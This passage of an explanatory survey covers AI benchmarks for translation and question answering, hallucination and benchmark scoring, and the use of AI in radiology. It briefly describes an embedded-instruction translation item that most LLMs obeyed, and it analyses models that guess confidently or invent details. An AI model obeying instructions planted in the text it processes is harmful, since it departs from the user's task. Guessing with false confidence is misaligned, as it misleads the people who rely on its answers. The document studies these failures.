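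Some items exploit the ability to follow instructions, which older systems lack. In one, the task is to translate a text into French, but the text begins with a bracketed instruction to translate it into Japanese. Most LLMs followed that instruction and wrote Japanese. Google Translate correctly translated the instruction into French along with the rest of the text.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 29 models in the published results, satisfying every rule on about 42% of items. GPT-5.6 Sol did so on about 32%, and Google Translate on less than 2%. These figures come from 911 text items chosen partly because they were especially difficult.

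Contributors to the benchmark were trying to make the models fail, so Gemini's score of 42% does not mean that it gets most ordinary sentences wrong. A model that made a serious error in one sentence out of a hundred would score zero if contributors submitted only the sentences it got wrong. Contributors needed an average of ten attempts to produce a valid item. Zouhar and colleagues say that the benchmark does not estimate the quality a typical user gets.

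The selection can't explain everything, however, because the 19 models that contributors never saw also did badly. The best of them passed about 19%. The models therefore share many weaknesses, as image classifiers do. A user who checks one model's translation against another's may well find the same error in both.

The researchers also had 22 people rate translations of 317 of the items, first without the rules and then with them:

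| | Human translation | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Raters without the rules | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| Raters with the rules | 90.8 | 68.1 |

Without the rules, the gap was only 4.4 points, even on items chosen because machines fail them. The gap was probably small partly because raters overlook real errors until someone points them out, as Popov's comparison suggests, and partly because some rules concern details that most readers don't mind. General LLM judges did worse than people, and all six that the researchers tried scored Gemini's translations above the human ones.

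In a further experiment, the researchers showed models the rules before they translated, and the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. An optimistic interpretation is that the models can already translate these sentences and only fail to detect what makes them difficult. If so, better prompts or more checking might fix most of the errors.

But many rules give away the answer, such as the rule that "babka" must mean a pastry. When the models wrote their own rules first, their pass rate rose only to 13.0%, so telling them to look for difficulties was far from enough. Rules that require a pun without supplying one are a better test of skill, but the average combines them with the rest. The result therefore shows that the models can usually produce a good translation once somebody has identified the problem, which people who need a translation because they can't read the original can rarely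 do.

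## Question answering

Question-answering systems differ from one another more than speech recognisers or translators do, because the question is often not the only input. Four designs matter here:

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-scoring pipeline | A question, and a stored library | One answer with a confidence score, or silence | IBM's Watson, 2011 |
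| Span extraction | A question, and a passage | Words copied from the passage | BERT, 2018 |
| Answering from parameters | A question alone | Newly written text | A large language model (LLM) without tools |
| Answering with search | A question, and documents the system finds | Newly written text, often with links | A chatbot with web search |

A network's weights are also called parameters. Scores for different designs are hard to compare because finding an answer in a given paragraph is much easier than recalling it or searching for it.

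### How Watson decided whether to answer

On the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, three contestants race to answer clues, and a wrong answer usually loses as much money as a right one earns. IBM's Watson beat two former champions on 14 January 2011, in a match that aired a month later, according to Ferrucci (2013), who led the project. This win was probably the best-known result in question answering when the open letter appeared four years later.

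Watson could not use the web during play, only a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news and literature. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) describe how it handled a clue:

1. It analysed the clue, including what type of thing the answer should be.
2. It searched the library and collected several hundred candidate answers. For about 85% of questions, the right answer was among the top 250.
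3. A quick filter reduced the candidates to about 100.
4. It searched again with each candidate added to the query, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence.
5. It merged duplicates, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and a model trained on old questions turned the scores into a confidence for each answer.
6. It pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the best answer was high enough.

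The answer to one clue was the person who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, and one retrieved passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Programs that counted matching words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. Another program compared the grammar of the clue and the passage, and it scored Nixon higher because the answer had to be the person pardoned. A different clue described someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594. The two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes, and a program that checked dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

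The last step is a small piece of decision theory. Suppose a clue is worth *V* and the probability that the answer is right is *p*. Ignoring the other players, the expected gain from answering is

*p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *V*

which is positive only if *p* is above one half. A contestant therefore needs to know how reliable each answer is. Ferrucci and colleagues compare two imaginary systems that would each get 40% of all questions right. If both answer only the half they are most confident about, the one with perfect confidence estimates gets 80% of those right, and the one with meaningless estimates still gets 40%.

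By 2010, when Watson answered 70% of the clues, it got about 85% of those right. Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62% of clues on average and got 92% of those right. Jennings also had to beat two people to the buzzer, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. An older IBM system, which had been among the best in government evaluations, got only 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues right after four weeks of adaptation.

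The result loosely fits the letter's explanation. Machine learning combined the scores, and computing power made the system fast enough to play, cutting the time per question from two hours on a single processor to three to five seconds on 2,500 processor cores. But much of the gain came from engineering, including more than 5,500 experiments in three years. The challenge was also narrower than the broadcast suggested, because IBM and the producers had left out clues with pictures or sound. The researchers wrote that a few games can't measure question-answering ability with any statistical confidence.

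### Copying the answer from a passage

Most researchers could not build a system like Watson, but they could compare methods on a much simpler task. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) presented the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and highlighted the answers. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the paragraph. For example, one paragraph says that precipitation "falls under gravity", the question asks what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity".

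SQuAD has two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If *P* is the share of the system's words that are in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's words that the system gave, then

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the reference is "Denver Broncos" and the system answers "the Denver Broncos team". Without "the", the answer has three words, two of which match the reference, so *P* is 2/3 and *R* is 1. The answer scores 0 for exact match and 0.8 for F1. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The final F1 is the average over all questions.

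F1 gives partial credit to answers that are a little too long, but it can also give credit to wrong answers. If the reference is "Battle of Olustee", the answer "Battle of Jacksonville" names the wrong battle but scores 0.67 because it shares two of three words.

### The reading claims of January 2018

A simple statistical model scored 51.0 F1 in 2016. Neural networks quickly improved on it, and on 15 January 2018 the Chinese company Alibaba announced an exact-match score of 82.44, against a human score of 82.304. Its chief scientist for language called this "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension", according to *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* on Alizila, the company's news site. Microsoft had scored 82.650 and describes its own system as the first to match people.

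The headline of Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) is stronger than either score supports. The article refers to a quiz of more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole collection, and the test set has only 9,533. Alibaba's lead of 0.136 points is therefore about 13 questions.

The human score was also a weak standard. Each test question had answers from at least three crowdworkers, and Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second worker's answer as the "human" attempt and the others as references. A machine's answer was compared with all the workers' answers, so it had one more chance to match than the human attempt did. Most human mismatches were over how many words to include, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) describes a question about the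 home of the Scottish Parliament that one person answered with "Edinburgh" and two with "Scottish Parliament building". The workers had about 24 seconds per question and earned six cents for each.

*NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a similar collection based on news articles, used a different method to measure human performance on SQuAD. It reported an F1 of 80.7, while SQuAD's creators had reported 90.5. That ten-point difference is much larger than the machines' lead of a fraction of a point.

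People also remained ahead on F1. For example, the R.M. Reader system equalled the human exact-match score of 82.3, but its F1 was 88.5, compared with 91.2 for people. When people's answers didn't match a reference exactly, they were usually closer to it than the system's were. Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told The Verge that SQuAD's creators had measured human answers to check the quality of the data, not to measure how well people read. Rajpurkar still thought the result was meaningful because, before SQuAD, nobody could have said with confidence that computers would ever match people even on factual questions of this kind.

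### Distracting sentences

SQuAD guarantees that the answer is in the paragraph, which makes shortcuts possible. If a question begins with "when" and the paragraph contains one date, a system can answer without understanding anything else. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this by adding one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. They wrote the sentences mostly by program:

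1. Change the important words of the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that conflicts with the real answer.

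The new sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it, so the right answer stays the same. In the main test, the researchers tried up to five versions of the sentence and kept the one that led to the worst answer.

| | Original paragraphs | One random added sentence | Most damaging sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 systems (F1) | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People (F1) | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

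The middle column is the fairer comparison. People make occasional mistakes, so counting only the worst of several attempts lowers their score even if the added sentences have no effect. With a single random sentence, people lost about 3 points and the systems almost 29. In a harsher version of the test, the researchers searched for the ten-word string, grammatical or not, that confused a system most, and the average F1 of four systems fell to 6.7.

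Jia and Liang point out that image classifiers have the opposite weakness, reacting to tiny changes that leave the meaning alone, while these systems failed to react when a changed word altered the meaning completely. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang noted a year later that systems trained on such sentences are much harder to fool with them. The test therefore exposed the limits of the training data at least as much as a permanent limit of the method.

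### Questions about other kinds of text

A system's score can fall even on a test that wasn't designed to mislead it. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated SQuAD's procedure with new Wikipedia articles and with three other sources, then tested more than 100 systems that had been submitted to SQuAD. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500.

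On the new Wikipedia questions, scores changed by only about 1.5 points on average, so years of competition on one test set had done little harm, as with ImageNet. The other sources show distribution shift:

| Source of the passages | Average fall in F1, systems | Fall in F1, people |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

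The researchers kept the question-writing procedure the same, so the type of text must explain most of the difference. Systems that scored higher on the original test lost less. On Amazon reviews, each additional point on the original test came with about 1.36 additional points on the new one.

The trained human answerers also did significantly better on the original questions than the crowdworkers of 2016, and about as well as the best systems of 2019. By this standard, the claims in January 2018 that systems had matched human performance were more than a year early.

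### Questions the passage doesn't answer

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) traced many of the shortcuts to SQuAD's guarantee that an answer exists. *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part I* (Gradient Flow) illustrates the problem with a passage in German. A reader who knows no German can still recognise the dates and may guess the right one.

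SQuAD 2.0 removed the guarantee that the paragraph contains the answer by adding 53,775 questions whose answers aren't in their paragraphs. Crowdworkers had to write questions that were relevant to the paragraph and had a plausible wrong answer in it. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, which it doesn't name. A crowdworker asked for the name of the treaty, and the tempting wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

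On an unanswerable question, a system scores 1 for declining to answer and 0 for anything else. A strong system that scored 85.8 F1 on the old test scored 66.3 on the new one, not far above the 48.9 it would have got by never answering. People scored 89.5 on the new test. This figure is more reliable than the earlier human score because it comes from a majority vote among an average of nearly five answers per question. About 7% of a sample of the "unanswerable" questions did have an answer, so a perfect score was not achievable.

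Four months later, Google's BERT network closed much of the gap. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a Transformer on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. An ordinary language model uses only the words to the left, which is a handicap when the clue to an answer comes after it. In a comparison on SQuAD, restricting the network to the left side lowered F1 from 87.9 to 77.8.

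To answer questions, BERT needs only two additional lists of numbers, which score every word in the passage as a possible start and a possible end of the answer. A span's score is the start score of its first word plus the end score of its last. If "Denver" has a start score of 5 and "Broncos" has an end score of 6, "Denver Broncos" scores 11. For SQuAD 2.0, a marker placed before the text stands for "no answer" and is scored the same way. If the marker scores 7, "Denver Broncos" leads by 4, and BERT gives it as the answer only if that lead exceeds a threshold the researchers set on practice data.

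| | SQuAD 1.1, exact match | SQuAD 1.1, F1 | SQuAD 2.0, exact match | SQuAD 2.0, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier entry | 86.0 | 91.7 | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 93.2 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| People | 82.3 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 89.5 |

BERT's score on SQuAD 1.1 comes from seven networks combined, with extra training on trivia questions, while its score on SQuAD 2.0 comes from a single network. Training a pretrained network on SQuAD took about half an hour on a specialised Google chip, because most of the learning had happened in pretraining. Other systems passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0 in 2019.

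### Answering without a given passage

People who ask a question rarely have a passage that contains the answer. An LLM without tools answers from its parameters. If its training text included often enough the fact that Cervantes wrote *Don Quixote*, it assigns a high probability to "Cervantes" when asked who wrote the book. It stores no list of facts and no record of where it learned them, so it can't look anything up or cite a source. Its parameters also contain no information about events after its training.

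A system with search turns the question into one or more queries, retrieves documents, and adds passages from them to the LLM's input. The LLM then answers from those passages. This lets it use recent events and obscure facts, and lets the user check the source. But the search may return a poor document, or the LLM may misreport a good one. The process combines the tasks of Watson, which had to find its evidence, and SQuAD, in which systems were given the passage to read.

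### From exams to research questions

Free-text answers are hard to score with exact match or F1, so researchers began testing LLMs on exam questions, many of them multiple-choice. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU in 2020, with questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 44% correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. By 2024 the best models had passed 90%, about what Hendrycks's team had estimated for experts in each subject. A later review found errors in roughly 6% of the questions, so differences between the top models mean little.

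GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, contains 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer with a web search. People with or pursuing doctorates in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. GPT-4 got 39%. In February 2026 Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen for quality and difficulty.

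Humanity's Last Exam, from January 2025, has 2,500 questions across many academic subjects. Its organisers kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, so early scores were bound to be low, as with the Last Translation Benchmark. GPT-4o scored about 3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% without tools and 51.4% with search and code, and newer models have very likely scored higher. The answer key is a problem here too, as the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflict with published evidence.

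Testing models on unpublished questions avoids contamination. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each well defined with a checkable final answer. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Graders had first marked several of its answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

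With 50 questions, the 95% interval around that 98% runs from about 89% to nearly 100%, and even the low end is an exceptionally strong result. The questions asked for calculations that a person had already specified precisely, so the score doesn't measure skill at choosing what to calculate. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests whole research projects, which take far more work than a quiz question. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.7 hours, 194 tool uses and a cost of about $27 per run.

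### Wrong answers in ordinary use

AI assistants can still answer simpler questions badly. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, missing or misleading in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Several answers still named Francis as the current pope after his death. The assistants made these errors even though they could search the web.

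For short factual questions, OpenAI has a test called SimpleQA, with 4,326 questions that each have one undisputed answer. In September 2025 the company compared two of its models without web search:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models answered about the same number of questions correctly, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI had picked questions that earlier models got wrong, so both models would be wrong less often on everyday questions.

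These tests are about a year older than *TheoPhysEval* and used weaker models, so progress explains part of the contrast with 49 out of 50. The questions also differ in kind. A physics problem contains what is needed to solve it, and a model can check its steps. But a model has to have learned, or be able to find, who the current pope is or when a stranger was born, because it can't work out such facts by reasoning.

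### Why language models guess

Like speech recognisers, LLMs can hallucinate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for citing court cases that a model had made up. The paper argues that a model that predicts text well can be expected to hallucinate even under ideal conditions.

The argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If the training text mentions many people's birthdays only once, it probably omits many others, just as a survey that records many species only once has probably missed some. A model whose probabilities match the text will spread some probability over plausible dates for people whose birthdays are missing from the text. When it writes one of these dates, the date is usually wrong.

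*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper with three co-authors at OpenAI, generalises this. One can use any language model to judge whether a statement is true by checking whether the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that rarely wrote false statements would therefore be a good judge. Conversely, a pretrained model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, apart from some correction terms. For example, if 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

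Kalai and colleagues argue that models often give these wrong answers instead of declining to answer because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is never worse. A developer who trains for high scores will end up with a model that guesses. On SimpleQA, o4-mini beats the more cautious model by 2 points if only right answers count.

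Their remedy is to change the scoring of the popular benchmarks rather than add more hallucination tests. The instructions would state a confidence level *t*, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average. At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1, which is the rule on *Jeopardy!*. Even a very small penalty would have reversed the ranking of OpenAI's two models, since GPT-5-thinking-mini comes out ahead as soon as a wrong answer costs more than about 0.04 points.

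### Replies to the scoring argument

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about scoring but adds that benchmarks are only part of the incentive, because training on human or machine ratings also rewards answers for sounding confident and detailed. Even WildBench, a test that uses real conversations and allows partial credit, appears to rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with small fabrications. If training on ratings does reward confidence, a developer could fix the scoring on every leaderboard and still train a model to give confident answers when it is unsure.

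Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raised a commercial objection in *The Conversation* in September 2025. Xing argued that a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30% of questions would soon lose its users, and that estimating confidence well takes extra computation that is hard to pay for in a cheap consumer product. The objection suggests that better tests might not change what companies sell, though it doesn't refute the argument about scoring. It is weaker for medicine or law, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a missing one.

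SQuAD 2.0 is a reason to doubt that the benefits of better scoring rules on one test carry over to others. It rewarded systems for declining questions that the passage did not answer, and by 2019 they did so about as well as people, yet the LLMs that followed still hallucinated often. Kalai and colleagues could answer that one such benchmark among dozens would never change much, which is why they want to change the dominant ones. SQuAD 2.0 also rewarded honesty about uncertainty only in part, because a system that declined a question the passage did answer scored 0, the same as for a wrong answer.

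A newer test comes closer to the proposal. In November 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer to its 6,000 factual questions and nothing for declining to answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy at launch, 53%, but it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 88% of the questions it didn't get right. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on about 50%, with little change in accuracy. Such a large drop in so short a time is good evidence that developers can train models to guess much less, although Google hasn't shown that the new scoring caused the improvement.

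## From the laboratory to everyday use

The "virtuous cycle" in the 2015 letter from the Future of Life Institute has four links: a better score, a usable product, revenue and data from its users, and more research, which raises the score again. (The letter mentions only the money, but data is often the more direct benefit.)

### What one point of error is worth

Suppose a company uses a speech recogniser to transcribe a billion words a year and pays 6 cents to have each wrong word corrected. If the recogniser's word error rate (WER) falls by one percentage point, ten million fewer words are wrong each year. The company saves $600,000 a year, which would pay for a few researchers.

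That sum assumes that the company already uses the recogniser. A new customer compares the machine's draft with paying a typist for the whole transcript. Let *h* be the cost per word of typing, *c* the cost per word of checking a draft, *r* the cost of fixing a wrong word and *e* the WER. If the checker finds every error, the draft is worth buying only when

*c* + *e* × *r* < *h*, or *e* < (*h* − *c*) / *r*

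In an invented example, typing costs 1.5 cents per word, checking machine output costs 0.6 cents per word, and fixing each wrong word costs 6 cents. Machine output is then cheaper than typing only if its error rate is below 15%. An improvement from 20% to 16% saves the customer nothing, because typing is still cheaper. Below 15%, each further percentage point saves $600,000 per billion words.

Machine translation eventually became good enough to be worth correcting. In the 1960s the US Air Force paid more for corrected machine translations than contract translators charged. In 2010 Mirko Plitt and François Masselot reported a test at the software company Autodesk in which translators worked 74% faster on average when they corrected drafts from a statistical system than when they translated from scratch.

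Checkers also miss errors. If they find a share *d* of them, and each missed error causes a loss *L*, the left-hand side becomes *c* + *e* × (*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *L*). For a tourist reading a menu, *L* is a disappointing meal, so nobody needs to check the translation. For a radiologist, *L* may be an undetected cancer, so an error rate that is acceptable for menus can be too high.

### Voice search and translation on phones

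From 2007 to 2010, Google ran GOOG-411, a free, voice-operated telephone directory. Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice-president, told InfoWorld in 2007 that the company mainly wanted recordings to build a speech recogniser, and that she doubted the service would make money.

In 2012 Google put deep neural networks into voice search on Android phones. A paper that Hinton and colleagues published that year reports a word error rate of 12.3% on Google's voice input, compared with 16.0% for the older method. By May 2015 Google reported an error rate of 8%, a figure cited in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016). A year later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that people in the United States spoke a fifth of their searches in its mobile app. Voice search is easy to make useful because users see the transcript at once and lose only a few seconds to a mistake.

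Neural translation spread even faster. Google began using it for Chinese to English in September 2016, two years after the first strong laboratory results. By November, Google was using it to translate eight languages to and from English, which covered more than a third of all requests. The service already had over 500 million users, who translated about 100 billion words a day. Google could move so quickly because it replaced the system behind a page that people already used, so they didn't have to learn anything new.

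For these products, better scores did lead to more use. Whether more use led to more revenue is harder to check, since both services were free and Google doesn't publish what they earned through advertising or phone sales. More use can also make training data worse. People posted Google's translations on websites, where the company's software could collect them as examples of human translation. In 2011 Ashish Venugopal and colleagues at Google proposed a hidden statistical watermark so that the company could recognise its own output and leave it out of training.

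### Watson's medical products

After Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM tried to turn it into a medical business. MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, spent about $62 million on a Watson-based treatment adviser and then shelved it, according to a University of Texas audit that became public in 2017. Doctors never used the system for routine care. The auditors mostly criticised how the hospital had bought it, and gave no opinion on whether the technology worked. They noted that the hospital had moved to new electronic records and that the adviser had not been made compatible with them.

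IBM developed a second product, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In 2018 the health news site STAT described internal IBM documents containing complaints about "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one test case, the patient was already bleeding severely, and the software suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The software's training had relied on a small number of invented patients. IBM spent about $4 billion buying health data companies, and in 2022 it sold most of its health business's data and software, reportedly for just over $1 billion.

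IBM trained Watson for the quiz on thousands of old clues with undisputed answers. In cancer care, by contrast, specialists disagree about treatments, results take years to appear, and many relevant facts are hard to extract from doctors' notes. IBM did not lack money or publicity, but Watson's quiz score was weak evidence of whether a hospital could use the product.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

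Radiology looked like a better candidate because its inputs are digital images and the question is often whether a disease is present. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction about machines from the advice to stop training radiologists.

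The advice depended on much stronger assumptions than the prediction. US radiology residencies often last five or six years, so halting training in 2016 would have reduced the supply of new radiologists from about 2021. That would have made sense only if, by then, machines could do most of the job and hospitals were allowed to use them for it.

Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists, the economist Christoph Herpfer says in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, the third-highest of any medical specialty, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. In 2024 it was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Consumer prices rose by about a third between 2015 and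 2024, so the real increase was closer to 12%.

Hospitals are still training more radiologists. They offered 1,241 places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than the year before, and filled 97.6% of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of radiologists to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

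Hinton said in 2025 that the forecast had been about image analysis alone. Even that narrower forecast is only partly right. In 2017 a network called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and companies have since built systems that do well in tests on hundreds of conditions. But on the 50 deliberately difficult cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best general-purpose model tested, 30%.

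Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, as Singh (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. At that pace, newer models may have closed much of the remaining gap. But doctors would still need to check a high-scoring model's answers. In a later version of the test with 200 cases, several leading models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, so a doctor can't use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

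### Many devices, few trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 AI medical devices by the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 1,094 of them, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The software firm IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 devices on the agency's list by 4 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that none of the devices authorised by June appeared to use generative AI. LLMs that can describe a scan were therefore not yet on the market as authorised diagnostic tools.

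Authorisation is weak evidence that patients benefit. For 1,376 of the 1,430 devices, the maker only had to show that the product was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for evidence on nearly the same set of devices. Only 34 had links to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Three out of 1,357 is very few, even allowing for devices that hardly need a mortality trial, such as those that sharpen images.

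Older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms shows why trials matter. It did well in controlled tests in the 1990s, and the FDA approved it in 1998. From 2001, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid radiologists about $7 extra per mammogram for using it. By 2010, radiologists used it on about 74% of mammograms. But in a comparison of 43 clinics, mostly before those payments began, the seven that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and did not find more cancer.

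One reason may be that the software changed how radiologists read. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists who saw the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without the marks found 68%. The difference was largest for cancers the software had missed, since readers seemed to take the absence of a mark as reassurance. In the earlier inequality, the software reduced *d*, the share of errors the human checker caught.

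Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. For 17 years, insurers had paid for the software's use whether or not it improved diagnosis. Payment rules still strongly influence which imaging tools become widespread, according to the market report summarised in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

### The Swedish mammography trial

There is much better evidence for a newer kind of mammography software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a randomised trial with 105,934 Swedish women. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software first produced a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read the images. The software also marked suspicious areas.

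| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, after a mammogram that seemed normal. The rates correspond to about 82 cases in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. But the researchers were testing whether AI was no more than 20% worse than standard reading. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% better to 18% worse, so AI narrowly met that criterion.

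Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom it correctly cleared. The rise in sensitivity does not necessarily mean that patients benefited, because it could come from finding small cancers that would never have caused symptoms. A clear fall in interval cancers would have been stronger evidence of benefit.

In a breast cancer screening trial, AI software found more cancers with no increase in false alarms, which older software had failed to do. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 29% more detected cancers and 44% less reading work for radiologists. The reduction in work came mainly from dropping the second reader. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads a mammogram, so hospitals there would save much less work unless the law and insurers let software read some images alone. The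 trial didn't test that, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

### Why radiologists are still in demand

The common explanation, that reading images is only part of the job, is weaker than it looks. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, teaching and advising other doctors. If software took over all the reading, and the other work grew by 25%, as the caseload did between 2018 and early 2025, hospitals would still need a fifth fewer radiologists (0.64 × 1.25 = 0.8). And as a commenter on Mousa's article pointed out, many radiologists now work remotely and spend far more than 36% of their time reading.

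Legal and financial rules probably matter more, because they would keep radiologists employed even if the software were perfect. Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, and one policy contains an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

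The rules also slow the use of new data to improve products. A company that retrains an approved model on new scans has generally had to submit it to the FDA again. Since 2022, US law has let companies get a plan for future changes approved in advance, which should shorten this step.

Reliability is another obstacle. Accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans the developer didn't use, and of the models whose test sites were reported in 2024, 38% had used data from only one hospital. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can also slow radiologists down because they have to sort true findings from false ones. As the software improves, its errors become rarer, and Smithsonian Magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* describes how hard it is to find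 the few wrong answers among many right ones.

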